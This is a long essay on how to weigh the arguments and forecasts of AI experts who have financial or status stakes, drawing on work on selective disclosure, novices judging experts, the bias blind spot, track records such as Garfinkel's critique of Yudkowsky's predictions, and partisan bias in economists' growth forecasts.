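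Suppose the product comes in ten grades, ten being the best, and the salesman can prove which grade it is. A salesman with a grade-ten product will prove it. One who stays silent must therefore have grade nine or lower, so a salesman with a grade-nine product gains by proving his grade too, and the same reasoning continues down to the bottom. Milgrom's proof is more general. Since the salesman could always disclose everything, he will never choose a report that makes the buyer think less of the product than the full data would. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either.

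A reader could be equally suspicious of the expert with four results and assume that any results left out are unfavourable. An expert who had a fifth favourable result would then show it.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of items of information. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable items and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. The same assumption is useful when reading a short article by an expert with a stake. If its weakest result is feeble, the results the expert left out are probably no better for their side.

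The reader can be less suspicious if someone with the opposite interest will show the missing items. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that this kind of competition can make up for a decision-maker's lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the example with ten results, a rival expert would show the six unfavourable ones, and even a naive reader who multiplied all ten together would arrive at 31%.

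Courts rely on the same idea, since either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each piece of evidence. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes. He is less hopeful when a question has many sides, or when its answer isn't obvious and two opposed camps may never find it.

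### Where the AI debate differs

Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom noted that this assumption could be dropped by making the buyer uncertain how many items of information the salesman has, but didn't pursue the idea.

In AI, nobody knows the total number of items, because there are hundreds of benchmarks and researchers can always make another. If the expert's four favourable results are the only favourable ones out of six, fast progress is 69% likely. With a total of eight, the probability is 50%, and with twelve it is 16%. A reader who thinks totals of six and ten are equally likely should end up at about 52%, so the expert's four true and relevant results have barely changed the reader's estimate.

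Laboratories also keep much of the evidence private, so it is hard for a rival to supply what they leave out. Suppose four of the six unfavourable results exist only in a laboratory's files. An outside professor can then show only two, and a reader who listens carefully to both sides will reach 69% instead of 31%.

Assuming that hidden evidence points to slow progress doesn't solve this, because laboratories have other reasons for secrecy. Anthropic, for example, said it redacted METR's assessment for fear of helping competitors. Results that would help a competitor might well be the ones that show the fastest progress, so the hidden evidence could point to fast progress instead.

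It can also be hard to tell whether a silent expert has bad results or no results. Suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance of running some test, good and bad results are equally likely, and it publishes only good ones. If it publishes nothing, the chance that it never ran the test is two-thirds, and the chance that the result was bad is only one-third. A laboratory with a bad result can therefore keep quiet without attracting much suspicion. Motivated experts are often silent because they stopped searching once they were satisfied, so they have no unfavourable results to disclose, however closely they are questioned.

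Competition also requires people whose interests conflict on the question at issue. A laboratory's investors and a safety researcher may disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both may benefit if the public believes that progress is fast. In that case, neither has much reason to publicise evidence of slow progress. Sceptical academics do have a reason, but they see less of what happens inside laboratories.

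Simply consulting more experts can even backfire. Thordal-Le Quement modelled a person who consults experts one at a time and can't tell which are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage the person from asking anyone else, and the person may end up worse off when more experts are available. But the experts in this model give no evidence that the person could check, so it applies better to judgements given without reasons than to arguments.

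### A novice facing two experts

Most readers can't count the missing results or tell how much each would matter. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what such a person can do when two experts contradict each other. The person is a novice, which for Goldman means that they have no opinion on the subject, or not enough confidence in their opinion to use it in choosing between the experts. He lists five possible sources of evidence:

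1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. assessments of the two experts by people qualified to judge them, including credentials;
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

An expert's argument can justify a novice in accepting its conclusion directly or indirectly. The justification is *direct* if the novice has good reason to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. The first view relies on this kind of justification, but many of an expert's premises are *esoteric*, meaning that a novice can't tell from their own knowledge whether they are true. *Indirect* justification comes from watching how the experts argue. If one expert answers everything the other says, and the other never answers in return, the first probably knows more, even if the novice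 can't evaluate any of the answers. Goldman warns that novices should be careful with this inference, because practice in debating can also make someone quick and smooth.

Indirect justification can partly protect a novice from selected evidence. If the professor raises a result that a laboratory's expert left out, and the expert immediately explains why it matters little to the question, the omission was probably harmless. If the expert seems never to have heard of the result, the novice has some evidence that the expert didn't search widely.

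Agreement from other experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's followers would agree either way, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Even among laboratory colleagues, who are not a guru's followers, the tenth person's agreement gives a novice little evidence beyond the first's if they have all read the same four favourable results.

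Goldman says that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, they should trust the other more. He cites a 1999 study of cancer-drug research that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports funded by non-profits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. But he thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious than one expert's financial interest, because it is harder to see and the colleagues who might corroborate the expert share it. His advice also doesn't settle a dispute in which both experts have a stake, as Clark and the professor do.

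Goldman suspects that track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a novice can find out later whether an expert was right without becoming an expert. For example, an ordinary person today can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. But track records can also mislead. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists who were estimating how often a coin lands heads and could see exactly how accurate each other's past predictions had been. When they let the best performers influence their beliefs, the community settled too early on a few people's opinions, which made it less accurate overall and worse at recognising its real experts.

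### Judging experts takes expertise

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are relevant and that people use them, but argues that using them well takes expertise that novices lack.

A well-prepared debater who is wrong will often outshine an expert who is right but debates less well, so a novice learns little from who seems to be winning. To tell whether experts agree independently, a novice has to know how much they should rely on each other. All scientists rely on colleagues somewhat, and the right amount varies by field. A track record clear enough to settle a dispute has usually settled it already. In the disputes that persist, the two sides also disagree about the record. Climate contrarians, for example, say that the temperature record has been manipulated.

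Bias is no easier to judge. People who reject mainstream climate science have financial incentives, but they point out that climate scientists need grants, and often prestige, too. Levy thinks a novice who seriously wonders whom to trust will find it difficult or impossible to work out which incentives cause more bias, though he doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised. Readers face the same problem when an AI lab employee points to a professor's threatened status and the professor points to the employee's shares.

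Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement on a question outside their field. We regard trespassers as unreliable even though they are experts in something, so we should expect novices to be at least as unreliable. In his view, the criteria only help us extend trust from institutions we already rely on to new people and claims. Two readers can apply them with equal care and reach opposite conclusions because they began by trusting different newspapers.

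This is also a problem for the second view. To discount an argument by the right amount, a reader has to know roughly how many results exist and how the expert chose among them, which is often harder to find out than whether the results the expert showed are correct. A reader who guesses is relying on their own judgement instead of the expert's, and may also want a particular answer about AI. But Levy concedes in a footnote that deciding between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, since the novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. For example, if Clark and the professor both accept a benchmark score, a reader needs to investigate it much less. So Levy's objection is a good reason to be unsure how large the discount should be, but not a reason to assume it is zero.

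### Refusing to be persuaded

Someone who can't assess arguments or tell whom to trust might decide to stop letting arguments persuade them. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) defends doing this in some fields. When Alexander was young, he read *Ages in Chaos* by the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. But the replies to the rebuttals seemed obviously correct too, and this continued for several more rounds.

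Reading other cranks finally helped him. They were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other. For example, one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. At least some of these arguments had to be wrong, and he hadn't been able to tell which. So he decided to believe the professors of archaeology and ignore any further arguments about the Bronze Age, however good they sounded.

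Alexander argues that this is the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound just as convincing to you as true ones, then the fact that an argument sounds convincing is no evidence that it is true (its likelihood ratio is 1), and you should keep the belief you started with. Anyone who holds the first view has to accept this for a reader who can't tell a good argument from a bad one, because that view's rule covers only arguments the reader can check.

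Several people disagreed in the comments. One thought that judging strange claims isn't that hard, because anybody can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and many errors are simple arithmetic. Another, Chris Hallquist, said that when he reads both sides of a dispute long enough, as he had with evolution and creationism, it becomes clear who is right. Alexander replied that evolution is a special case, partly because a community of well-informed people writes point-by-point rebuttals of creationist arguments, whereas historians rarely bother to answer pseudohistorians.

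Alexander's policy works better for the Bronze Age than for AI. He could defer to professors of archaeology, but the people with the best credentials in AI often have the largest stakes, and they disagree with each other. Keeping one's existing beliefs is also risky when the subject changes this quickly. A person who refused in 2025 to hear any argument that AI would soon solve famous mathematical problems would have been wrong by September 2026. Alexander uses the policy only for carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about. He is glad that some people never adopt it, because only they can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

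### Looking for the missing items

Another of Hallquist's points helps to answer the second view. He wrote that believing one person's argument without investigating further means trusting them not to have left out relevant evidence, as well as not to have said anything false. Somebody who holds the first view should reply to the problem of selection by saying that the reader should look for what the expert may have left out, and not discount what the expert did show.

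The calculation with ten results supports this reply. Suppose a reader distrusts the expert and gives each of the four favourable results a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.5. The reader will then put the probability of fast progress at 59%. If the professor then shows the six unfavourable results and the reader counts them in full, the probability falls to 11%, when it should be 31%. The reader has penalised the expert twice for the same omission, first by discounting the four favourable results and again by adding the six unfavourable ones.

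People who already know the other side's evidence have even less reason to discount an argument. A reader who has seen only the six unfavourable results should put fast progress at 8%. If an expert with an obvious stake then shows them the other four, they should give each result its full weight and go to 31%, because they have now seen all ten. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments just because someone selected them. If an argument annoys you, he says, you probably already know the subject and your own side's best points, so you have no reason to suppose there is more evidence in your favour that you haven't seen. He ends *The Bottom Line* with a similar warning, that it is still probably daytime even if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining.

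Readers who aren't experts can still look for missing items by asking each expert which results the other side would mention. They can be wary of an expert who can't name any. They can also give more weight to results that nobody had a chance to select, such as all the scores on a benchmark that both sides agreed on before anyone ran it. Those results belong in the top row of the table, whoever reports them.

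This reply works only when the missing items are available. If they are in a laboratory's files, or if nobody has looked for them, the reader has to estimate what they would show. In that case the second view is right that an expert's selection should make the reader less confident in the expert's conclusion. Clark and the professor may both have left out unwelcome results, so the reader who heard them and arrived at 25% can't tell whether that is too high or too low without some idea of who left out more.

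## Third view: set motives aside and use the forecaster's record

On the third view, Clark's position at Anthropic and the professor's threatened status should hardly change the weight of anything they say, whether or not they argue for it. To decide how far to trust their judgement, a reader should compare their past predictions with what happened.

People who hold this view accept that motives distort judgement, but they doubt that readers can tell whose judgement has been distorted. Nearly everybody who knows much about AI has something to gain or lose from it, so a reader can accuse almost any expert of bias without doing any research. People mostly accuse those they disagree with. A reader who discounts experts for bias will therefore tend to discount the ones they already thought were wrong.

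Even careful thinkers attribute disagreement to the other person's bias. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, recalls that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick talked about politics at length, patiently and with open minds, and never agreed. Putnam then wrote that a "complex of emotions and judgments" had kept Nozick from seeing the matter properly, though Nozick could have written the same about him.

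### The bias blind spot

The *bias blind spot* is people's tendency to notice bias in others much more than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) told 24 Stanford students about eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students may really be less biased than other Americans, but that wouldn't explain why the next year's class rated themselves at 5.05 and their average classmate at 5.85. Both ratings describe the same group, so accurate ratings would have been about equal.

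In a second study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The researchers then explained that most people do this, and asked the students how an objective measure would compare with their own ratings. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too favorably, and about one in eight thought they had been too modest.

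The last study resembles a dispute about benchmarks. Twenty pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. Students in those pairs rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. They rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 out of 7 and the influence on themselves at 3.57. Nearly all of this difference came from the students with high scores, who rated their partner at 5.00 and themselves at 3.67. If laboratory staff are like these students, those whose system has just done well on a benchmark will more easily see why a professor might want to call the benchmark meaningless than why they themselves might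 want to call it important.

These samples were small, but replications with several hundred people have since found the same gap between how people rate their own bias and how they rate other people's. The cause is less certain. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) compared three explanations and found most support for one based on conversational processes. Part of the gap may therefore come from how people interpret the questions rather than from a lack of self-knowledge.

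Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the bias blind spot. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) built a 14-item scale to measure it and found that scores were largely unrelated to intelligence or decision-making skill. People who scored high paid less attention to advice and benefited less from training meant to reduce another bias. Only one of the 661 adults in this research claimed to be more biased than average.

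Knowing about bias may even make people worse at judging it. In two of the three large studies in *Bias in bias recognition* (2020), people who believed strongly that biases exist showed an especially large gap between the bias they saw in others and the bias they saw in themselves. Yudkowsky warns in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* that this knowledge gives people more ammunition against anything they don't like. Disliking someone may have a similar effect, since participants in *Everyone I don't like is biased* (2026) thought they were considerably less biased than an acquaintance they disliked. Readers who have just learned about motivated reasoning may therefore be quicker to see it in the AI experts they like less.

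### Four ways to write off an opponent

Ballantyne uses *debunking* to mean giving someone's word less weight on the grounds that they are biased. He examines four ways people might justify this when they disagree with someone as clever and well informed as they are.

One way to conclude that an opponent is biased is to assume that you are right about AI and reason that, because your opponent has the same evidence and ability, only bias can explain the mistake. If this were good reasoning, nobody would ever have to change their mind when someone disagreed with them, even someone who knew far more.

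People can also appeal to evidence that leaves only one reasonable conclusion. Some members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space and know the arguments, so we can fairly conclude that something is wrong with how they think. The same reasoning would work today against somebody who denied that AI systems can prove new theorems. It doesn't work against Clark or the professor, because the existing evidence leaves more than one reasonable answer about the end of 2028.

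The philosopher Richard Fumerton believes that he has more self-knowledge than many other academics and therefore a more neutral perspective, so he thinks he can partly discount their disagreement. Ballantyne answers with the example of a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair her reasoning without her noticing. Even if she checks her fuel calculations and finds them correct, she shouldn't trust them much until an instrument shows that she has enough oxygen. Feeling objective is similarly poor evidence of being objective, because biased judgements feel the same as unbiased ones.

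The most promising method is to name something that is known to bias people. In an example from David Christensen, you attend a contest for young musicians and are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, since few parents judge their children impartially. But he might also be a professional judge of such contests, trained to avoid favouritism, and Ballantyne thinks people seldom look for such facts about their opponents. People also tend to expect more bias in others than there is, and to overlook biases they share with those they criticise.

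He concludes that we can explain disagreement away as bias much less often than we would like, and that we should hold many of our controversial opinions with less confidence.

### Equal weight and Independence

The *equal weight view* implies a large loss of confidence. According to this view, if you considered someone just as likely as you to be right about a question, and then learn that they disagree with you, you should give their opinion as much weight as your own. If the professor regarded Clark as such a peer, the professor could not stay at 5%. A plain average of 5% and 60% is about 33%, and averaging the log odds gives 22%, but either would be a big change.

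The professor could keep the same view by deciding that Clark was never a peer. But under Christensen's principle of *Independence*, a reason for downgrading an opponent must not depend on the reasoning that led you to your own side of the dispute. The professor can't argue that AI research is too hard to automate by 2028 and that Clark, who disagrees, must therefore be a poor judge of AI. But the professor can point out that Clark co-founded an AI company, which is true however fast AI progresses. Likewise, the reason to discount the father's opinion is that he is Aksel's father, not that Kirsten played better.

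Independence seems a sensible rule for forecasts that depend on how to weigh many incomplete and conflicting signs, such as a forecast about 2028. If people let themselves use the disputed reasoning to judge their opponents, they could dismiss every one of them without learning anything new. Some philosophers reject Independence. They ask why you should put your reasoning aside when judging the people who disagree, if that reasoning really is good. This objection is strongest where the evidence is overwhelming. For example, it seems absurd to ignore the evidence that the earth is round when deciding how seriously to take flat-earthers.

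### When a stake justifies a discount

A stake passes this test if the reader could have known about it, and predicted its effect, before hearing what the expert thinks. A stake is usually easy to discover, but its effect is harder to establish because the evidence has to come from outside the dispute. Such evidence exists for drug companies. In Goldman's figures on cancer-drug research, reports they funded reached unfavourable conclusions much less often than reports funded by non-profits. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI laboratories, although it is reasonable to expect that owning shares in one encourages optimism about its products.

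The professor's case is less clear. If the professor had said 60%, a suspicious reader could have attributed it to a wish for grants or a fear of seeming out of date. A reader who would have blamed the professor's position for either answer has no independent reason to discount the forecast, because that reader decided which way the professor was biased only after hearing it.

Even a good reason matters little if the other side has an equally good one. In the first view's invented example, an expert who wants a claim to be true accepts it 90% of the time when the case for it is good and 80% of the time when the case is bad. An expert with the opposite stake would reject it 90% of the time when the case is bad and 80% of the time when the case is good. Suppose two such experts judge the same case separately, and one affirms the claim while the other denies it.

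| Who has a stake | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Neither expert | 50% |
| Both, in opposite directions | 50% |
| Only the expert who affirms it | 27% |
| Only the expert who denies it | 73% |

When the two sides have equal and opposite stakes, the reader should reach the same answer as if they had ignored both. A reader who notices only one stake will be off by 23 percentage points. Given what Pronin and colleagues found, the overlooked stake is likely to belong to the side the reader agrees with.

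Stakes cancel like this only if they are about equally strong and favor opposite answers to the same question. A safety researcher and an investor in an AI laboratory may both benefit if people believe in rapid progress, in which case their stakes don't cancel on the question of speed.

Research on politics gives some support for assuming that the biases on each side are equally strong. The psychologist Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind*. Stewart-Williams reports that they found left and right to be about equally biased. Many scholars had been confident that conservatives were more biased, perhaps partly because the field is largely liberal. But these experiments compared citizens with similar kinds of attachment to a party. Nobody has shown that different kinds of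 stake, such as a founder's shares and a professor's pride, have equal effects.

### Accusations between the AI camps

Both sides of the AI debate accuse each other of motivated reasoning. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues at a Boston University laboratory that studies mind and morality accuse both. They say readers should discount the predictions of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who lead AI companies and benefit if the public believes them. They also say academics, writers and artists accept weak arguments against AI because the technology threatens their income and status. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

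The comparison is funny, but taxi drivers also know things about Uber that its customers don't. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their accusation doesn't refute any argument, and that the only way to tell whether the critics' position has distorted or sharpened their view is to examine the critics' arguments. They then do this. On the environment, for example, they calculate that a year of heavy chatbot use causes about 11 kg of carbon dioxide emissions, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes a year. They take worries about future growth in electricity demand more seriously. A reader can check all of this without knowing why anybody dislikes AI, so the accusation adds nothing to this part of their case.

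A critic could blame self-interest whether AI companies called their products dangerous or safe. Sceptics often say that warnings of catastrophe are marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying, and some people at AI companies may well think this way. But the companies also have a commercial reason to call their products safe. And marketing doesn't explain why people who sell no AI, such as Yudkowsky, give the same warnings, though they have stakes of their own.

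Louis Rosenberg, the chief executive of Unanimous AI, made the opposite accusation in an article about "AI denialism". He argued that people who call AI output slop, or say that progress has hit a wall, are in the first stage of grief because they fear losing their intellectual supremacy to machines. Richard Stevens, a lawyer, replied in the Mind Matters article *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* that Rosenberg named no one who held these opinions. He also accused Rosenberg of confusing *denialism*, which means rejecting established facts, with *denial*, a common reaction to unwelcome news. Both have a visible stake, since Rosenberg runs an AI company and Stevens is a fellow of a centre that promotes the idea that humans are exceptional.

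Stevens is right that readers can't test a diagnosis of unnamed people. But even if Rosenberg argued badly, the people he criticised could still have been wrong about AI. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that rapid progress was ending, whether or not the people who made it were calm and disinterested.

### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

In 2022, Yudkowsky was writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which looked mainly at Yudkowsky's record. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's arguments were well worth reading, but that his probability of disaster should get no more weight than that of anyone else who was clever and had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate for this century was a percentage in the low to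 middle single digits.

Garfinkel gave six examples, which he openly described as cherry-picked, and considered two of them clear failures. In about 1999, when he was around 20, Yudkowsky expected revolutionary nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he expected his small team to create an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The third example came from a debate in 2008 with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement building an AI that would improve itself and quickly transform the world, with little computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. (Hanson also made a bad call in that debate, by praising an AI project that now looks like a dead end.)

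The remaining examples were that Yudkowsky had overrated two sets of arguments about AI risk and had never publicly acknowledged his mixed record. The charge that he overrated arguments is difficult to use under Independence, because someone who finds those arguments convincing won't count his confidence in them as a mistake. Judging this part of his record therefore requires taking a side in the dispute that the record was supposed to help settle. Garfinkel saw the problem and told readers to disregard that example if they found his criticism of the early arguments unfair.

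Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed with the post, though he also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. He wrote that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". In his view, most people without embarrassing predictions have never made any big claims. If we judge people by their misses, we will listen to those who say little or who report a blend of everybody else's opinions. Ngo thought deference on big questions is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done better at this than almost anyone.

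Garfinkel answered that Ngo had combined two questions. One is whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, which Garfinkel didn't dispute. The other is whether his probability estimates deserve unusual weight. People who already take AI risk seriously need to know whether the danger is nearer 5% or 99%.

Another participant, Rohin Shah, gave an example of why the number matters. Work to prevent engineered pandemics from destroying humanity is worth doing only if AI doesn't destroy it first. If the chance of doom from AI is 95%, that divides the value of the work by 20. If the chance is below 50%, it divides it by less than two. Ngo replied that readers could correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still learn from his whole picture of the problem. Suppose the value of an organisation depends on a few claims that Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and Ngo 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure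 and giving it 30% of the weight produces

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205,

which is only about twice Ngo's own figure. He thought that a factor of two would rarely change a decision about funding in such an uncertain field.

Ngo gives a good reason to read original thinkers closely, but Garfinkel's distinction is more useful for weighing a judgement given without an argument. A person can be the first to see a danger and still misjudge its size. Garfinkel argued mainly from Yudkowsky's record, but he later added that a pioneer may be attached to the theory, which is an identity stake, and may have been early partly because of overconfidence. As a comparison, he said that the first person to take seriously the idea that Covid came from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. He agreed that pioneers deserve more weight because they have usually thought about the subject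 for longest.

He also admitted mistakes. He had used the first examples that came to mind and hadn't explained how he found them. He had doubted that they were representative and labelled them cherry-picked instead of taking the time to give a full account. He conceded that the post also did too little to support its main claim about how much to defer. A reader of the LessWrong link-post had already asked why anyone would publish examples they knew to be cherry-picked.

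A list of failures is selected evidence, as is an expert's list of favourable results. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of twenty events an 80% chance will still be wrong about four of them on average. A critic who publishes only those four can make an excellent forecaster look hopeless. A fair record includes every prediction of a given kind, and the kind should preferably be chosen by someone who is neither an admirer nor a critic of the forecaster. Ballantyne recommends something similar when he points to recusal, where journal editors and judges step aside from cases in which they have an interest.

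### When there is hardly any record

The main objection to the third view is that people can rarely check the most important AI forecasts in time for the results to help. Nobody can check in 2026 whether Clark was right about the end of 2028, and nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction.

A few results are also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose a forecaster says 90% each time, and we think it equally likely that such events happen 90% of the time (so the forecaster is calibrated) or 70% of the time. If the first two events happen, the chance that the forecaster is calibrated rises only from 50% to 62%. If neither happens, it falls to 10%. A calibrated forecaster would typically need about 26 resolved questions to bring the odds of being calibrated to 20 to 1. Few people have made that many clear predictions about transformative AI, and fewer have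 seen them resolve. Readers can use predictions about next year's systems instead, but only by assuming that skill at one-year forecasts carries over to ten-year forecasts.

Where the record is this thin, a known stake may be the best evidence a reader has about the speaker. If one expert owns shares in a company that depends on the answer and another has nothing comparable to gain, it would be strange to trust their unexplained numbers equally just because neither has a record. The difficulties in judging bias are reasons to look for stakes on both sides, including one's own, and to decide which way each would be expected to skew a forecast before hearing the forecasts, but they don't justify making no discount for bias at all.

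But they don't settle how large the discount should be. Clark and the professor have opposing stakes, if the obvious guess about the professor is right, and we have no measure of how strong either stake is. To estimate that, a reader would have to look at fields where experts with known loyalties made forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

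## How far political allegiance bends expert forecasts

Researchers can test for partisan bias in political and economic forecasts because they can often find out which party an expert supports, and elections, growth figures and company earnings show within months or a few years whether a forecast was right. Studies have found effects ranging from nothing detectable to errors of more than 20 percentage points, so it matters a good deal what each team measured.

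### Tetlock's left and right

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting experts' forecasts about politics and economics for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014).

For a typical question in Tetlock's study, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts averaged 12 years in their field and barely beat a "chimp" that gives every outcome a one-third chance. They did worse than simple rules that extend the recent past into the future, but far better than Berkeley undergraduates. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that reuses some of Tetlock's questions,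 says reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did.

Tetlock then looked for traits that correlated with accuracy. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarizes the results. Being on the left or the right made no significant difference, and neither did education, years of experience or access to classified information. Famous experts did slightly worse. Tetlock also placed experts on a scale from "doomsters" to "boomsters" by their optimism about human prospects, which was only weakly related to accuracy. That scale is the study's closest parallel to the division between risk-concerned and risk-sceptical forecasters of AI.

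Tetlock found that neither left nor right forecast noticeably better than the other, but political allegiance could still have biased both. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and a supporter of the government says 60% while an opponent says 40%. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50%. Both are biased but equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not show how far each leaned.

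The way experts thought was the best predictor of their accuracy. Tetlock classed them as *hedgehogs* or *foxes*, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog knows one big thing and applies it everywhere, while a fox draws on many smaller ideas and more readily sees the case for the other side. Foxes were more accurate than random guessing, and hedgehogs were less accurate. Extreme political views made little difference to foxes' accuracy, but extreme hedgehogs did far worse than moderate ones. Hedgehogs also did worse inside their own fields than outside them, perhaps because knowing more about a subject makes it easier to defend a favourite theory.

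The experts were also slow to change their minds. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. If the evidence should have taken an expert from 80% down to 40%, a typical fox would have gone to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to about 72%. Many experts excused a wrong forecast by saying they had nearly been right. Collins notes that almost none of them extended this excuse to people who had wrongly predicted the opposite.

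Hedgehogs disagreed with each other about what the big thing was, so averaging their forecasts largely cancelled out their errors. The average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts.

A reader of AI forecasts has some reason to worry more about whether an expert explains everything with one theory than about which camp the expert belongs to. But Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, and nobody won or lost publicly. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that he hadn't designed the study to bring out people's best performance. Experts who forecast under their own names have an audience to please and a reputation for accuracy to protect, which could make their bias stronger or weaker.

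### Republican and Democratic economists

The Wall Street Journal has surveyed economists about the American economy since the 1980s and publishes their names. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) uses the survey to compare Republican and Democratic forecasters. Under Republican presidents, Republican economists predicted 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth than Democratic ones, and their forecasts were less accurate. The researchers found no such gap for inflation, unemployment or interest rates.

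An earlier draft with the same title, by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), describes how they identified the economists' parties. They searched voter registrations, political donations and jobs in presidential administrations. Of the 233 forecasters in the survey, they kept 111 with a clear affiliation, split almost evenly between the parties. These were the average forecasts for growth two quarters ahead, as an annual rate:

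| | Under Democratic presidents | Under Republican presidents |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic economists | 2.60% | 2.68% |
| Republican economists | 2.64% | 3.11% |

The draft presents the result differently from the 2025 paper. It leads with the change in the gap between the parties, correctly reporting that Democratic economists' growth forecasts, relative to Republican economists', are about 0.4 points higher under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The table shows that Republicans' forecasts rose by almost half a point when a Republican took office, while Democrats' forecasts hardly changed. Someone who read only the draft's main result might instead think that Democrats become overly optimistic under their own presidents. The draft does say that the effect comes mainly from Republican presidencies, but the 2025 version puts this first.

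The gap in the forecasts seems solid. It stayed between 0.37 and 0.50 points when the researchers left out any one president (counting Reagan and the elder Bush together), and it remained when they adjusted for recessions. It also shifted when midterm elections changed control of Congress.

The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. In the draft, Republican economists missed by an average of about 3.2 points under Republican presidents and Democratic economists by 2.8. Under Democratic presidents, the figures were 1.5 and 1.4. Both groups' errors were therefore about twice as large under Republican presidents, a much bigger difference than the one between the groups. All four American recessions between 1990 and 2020 began under Republican presidents, so anyone who expected extra growth in those years was likely to look wrong, even if they had good reasons. When the researchers compared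 the average forecast of each party, the Republican average was significantly less accurate under presidents of both parties. The evidence that this gap grew under Republican presidents is weaker, since the increase was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for forecaster and month.

### Why growth and not unemployment

Kay and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which forecasters combine noisy data with a *prior*, meaning what they believed before seeing the data. In its simplest form,

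forecast = *w* × data + (1 − *w*) × prior,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. A sensible forecaster gives reliable data a weight close to 1 and noisy data a lower weight. If two economists see the same data and give it the same weight, the data term cancels when we subtract one forecast from the other:

gap between forecasts = (1 − *w*) × gap between priors.

Suppose a Republican economist's prior for growth is one percentage point higher than a Democrat's. If growth data are noisy enough that both economists give them a weight of 0.6, their forecasts will differ by 0.4 points. If both give unemployment data a weight of 0.95, a prior gap of the same size will shrink to 0.05 points. The economists could therefore be equally partisan about growth and unemployment, but the effect would be hard to detect in their unemployment forecasts.

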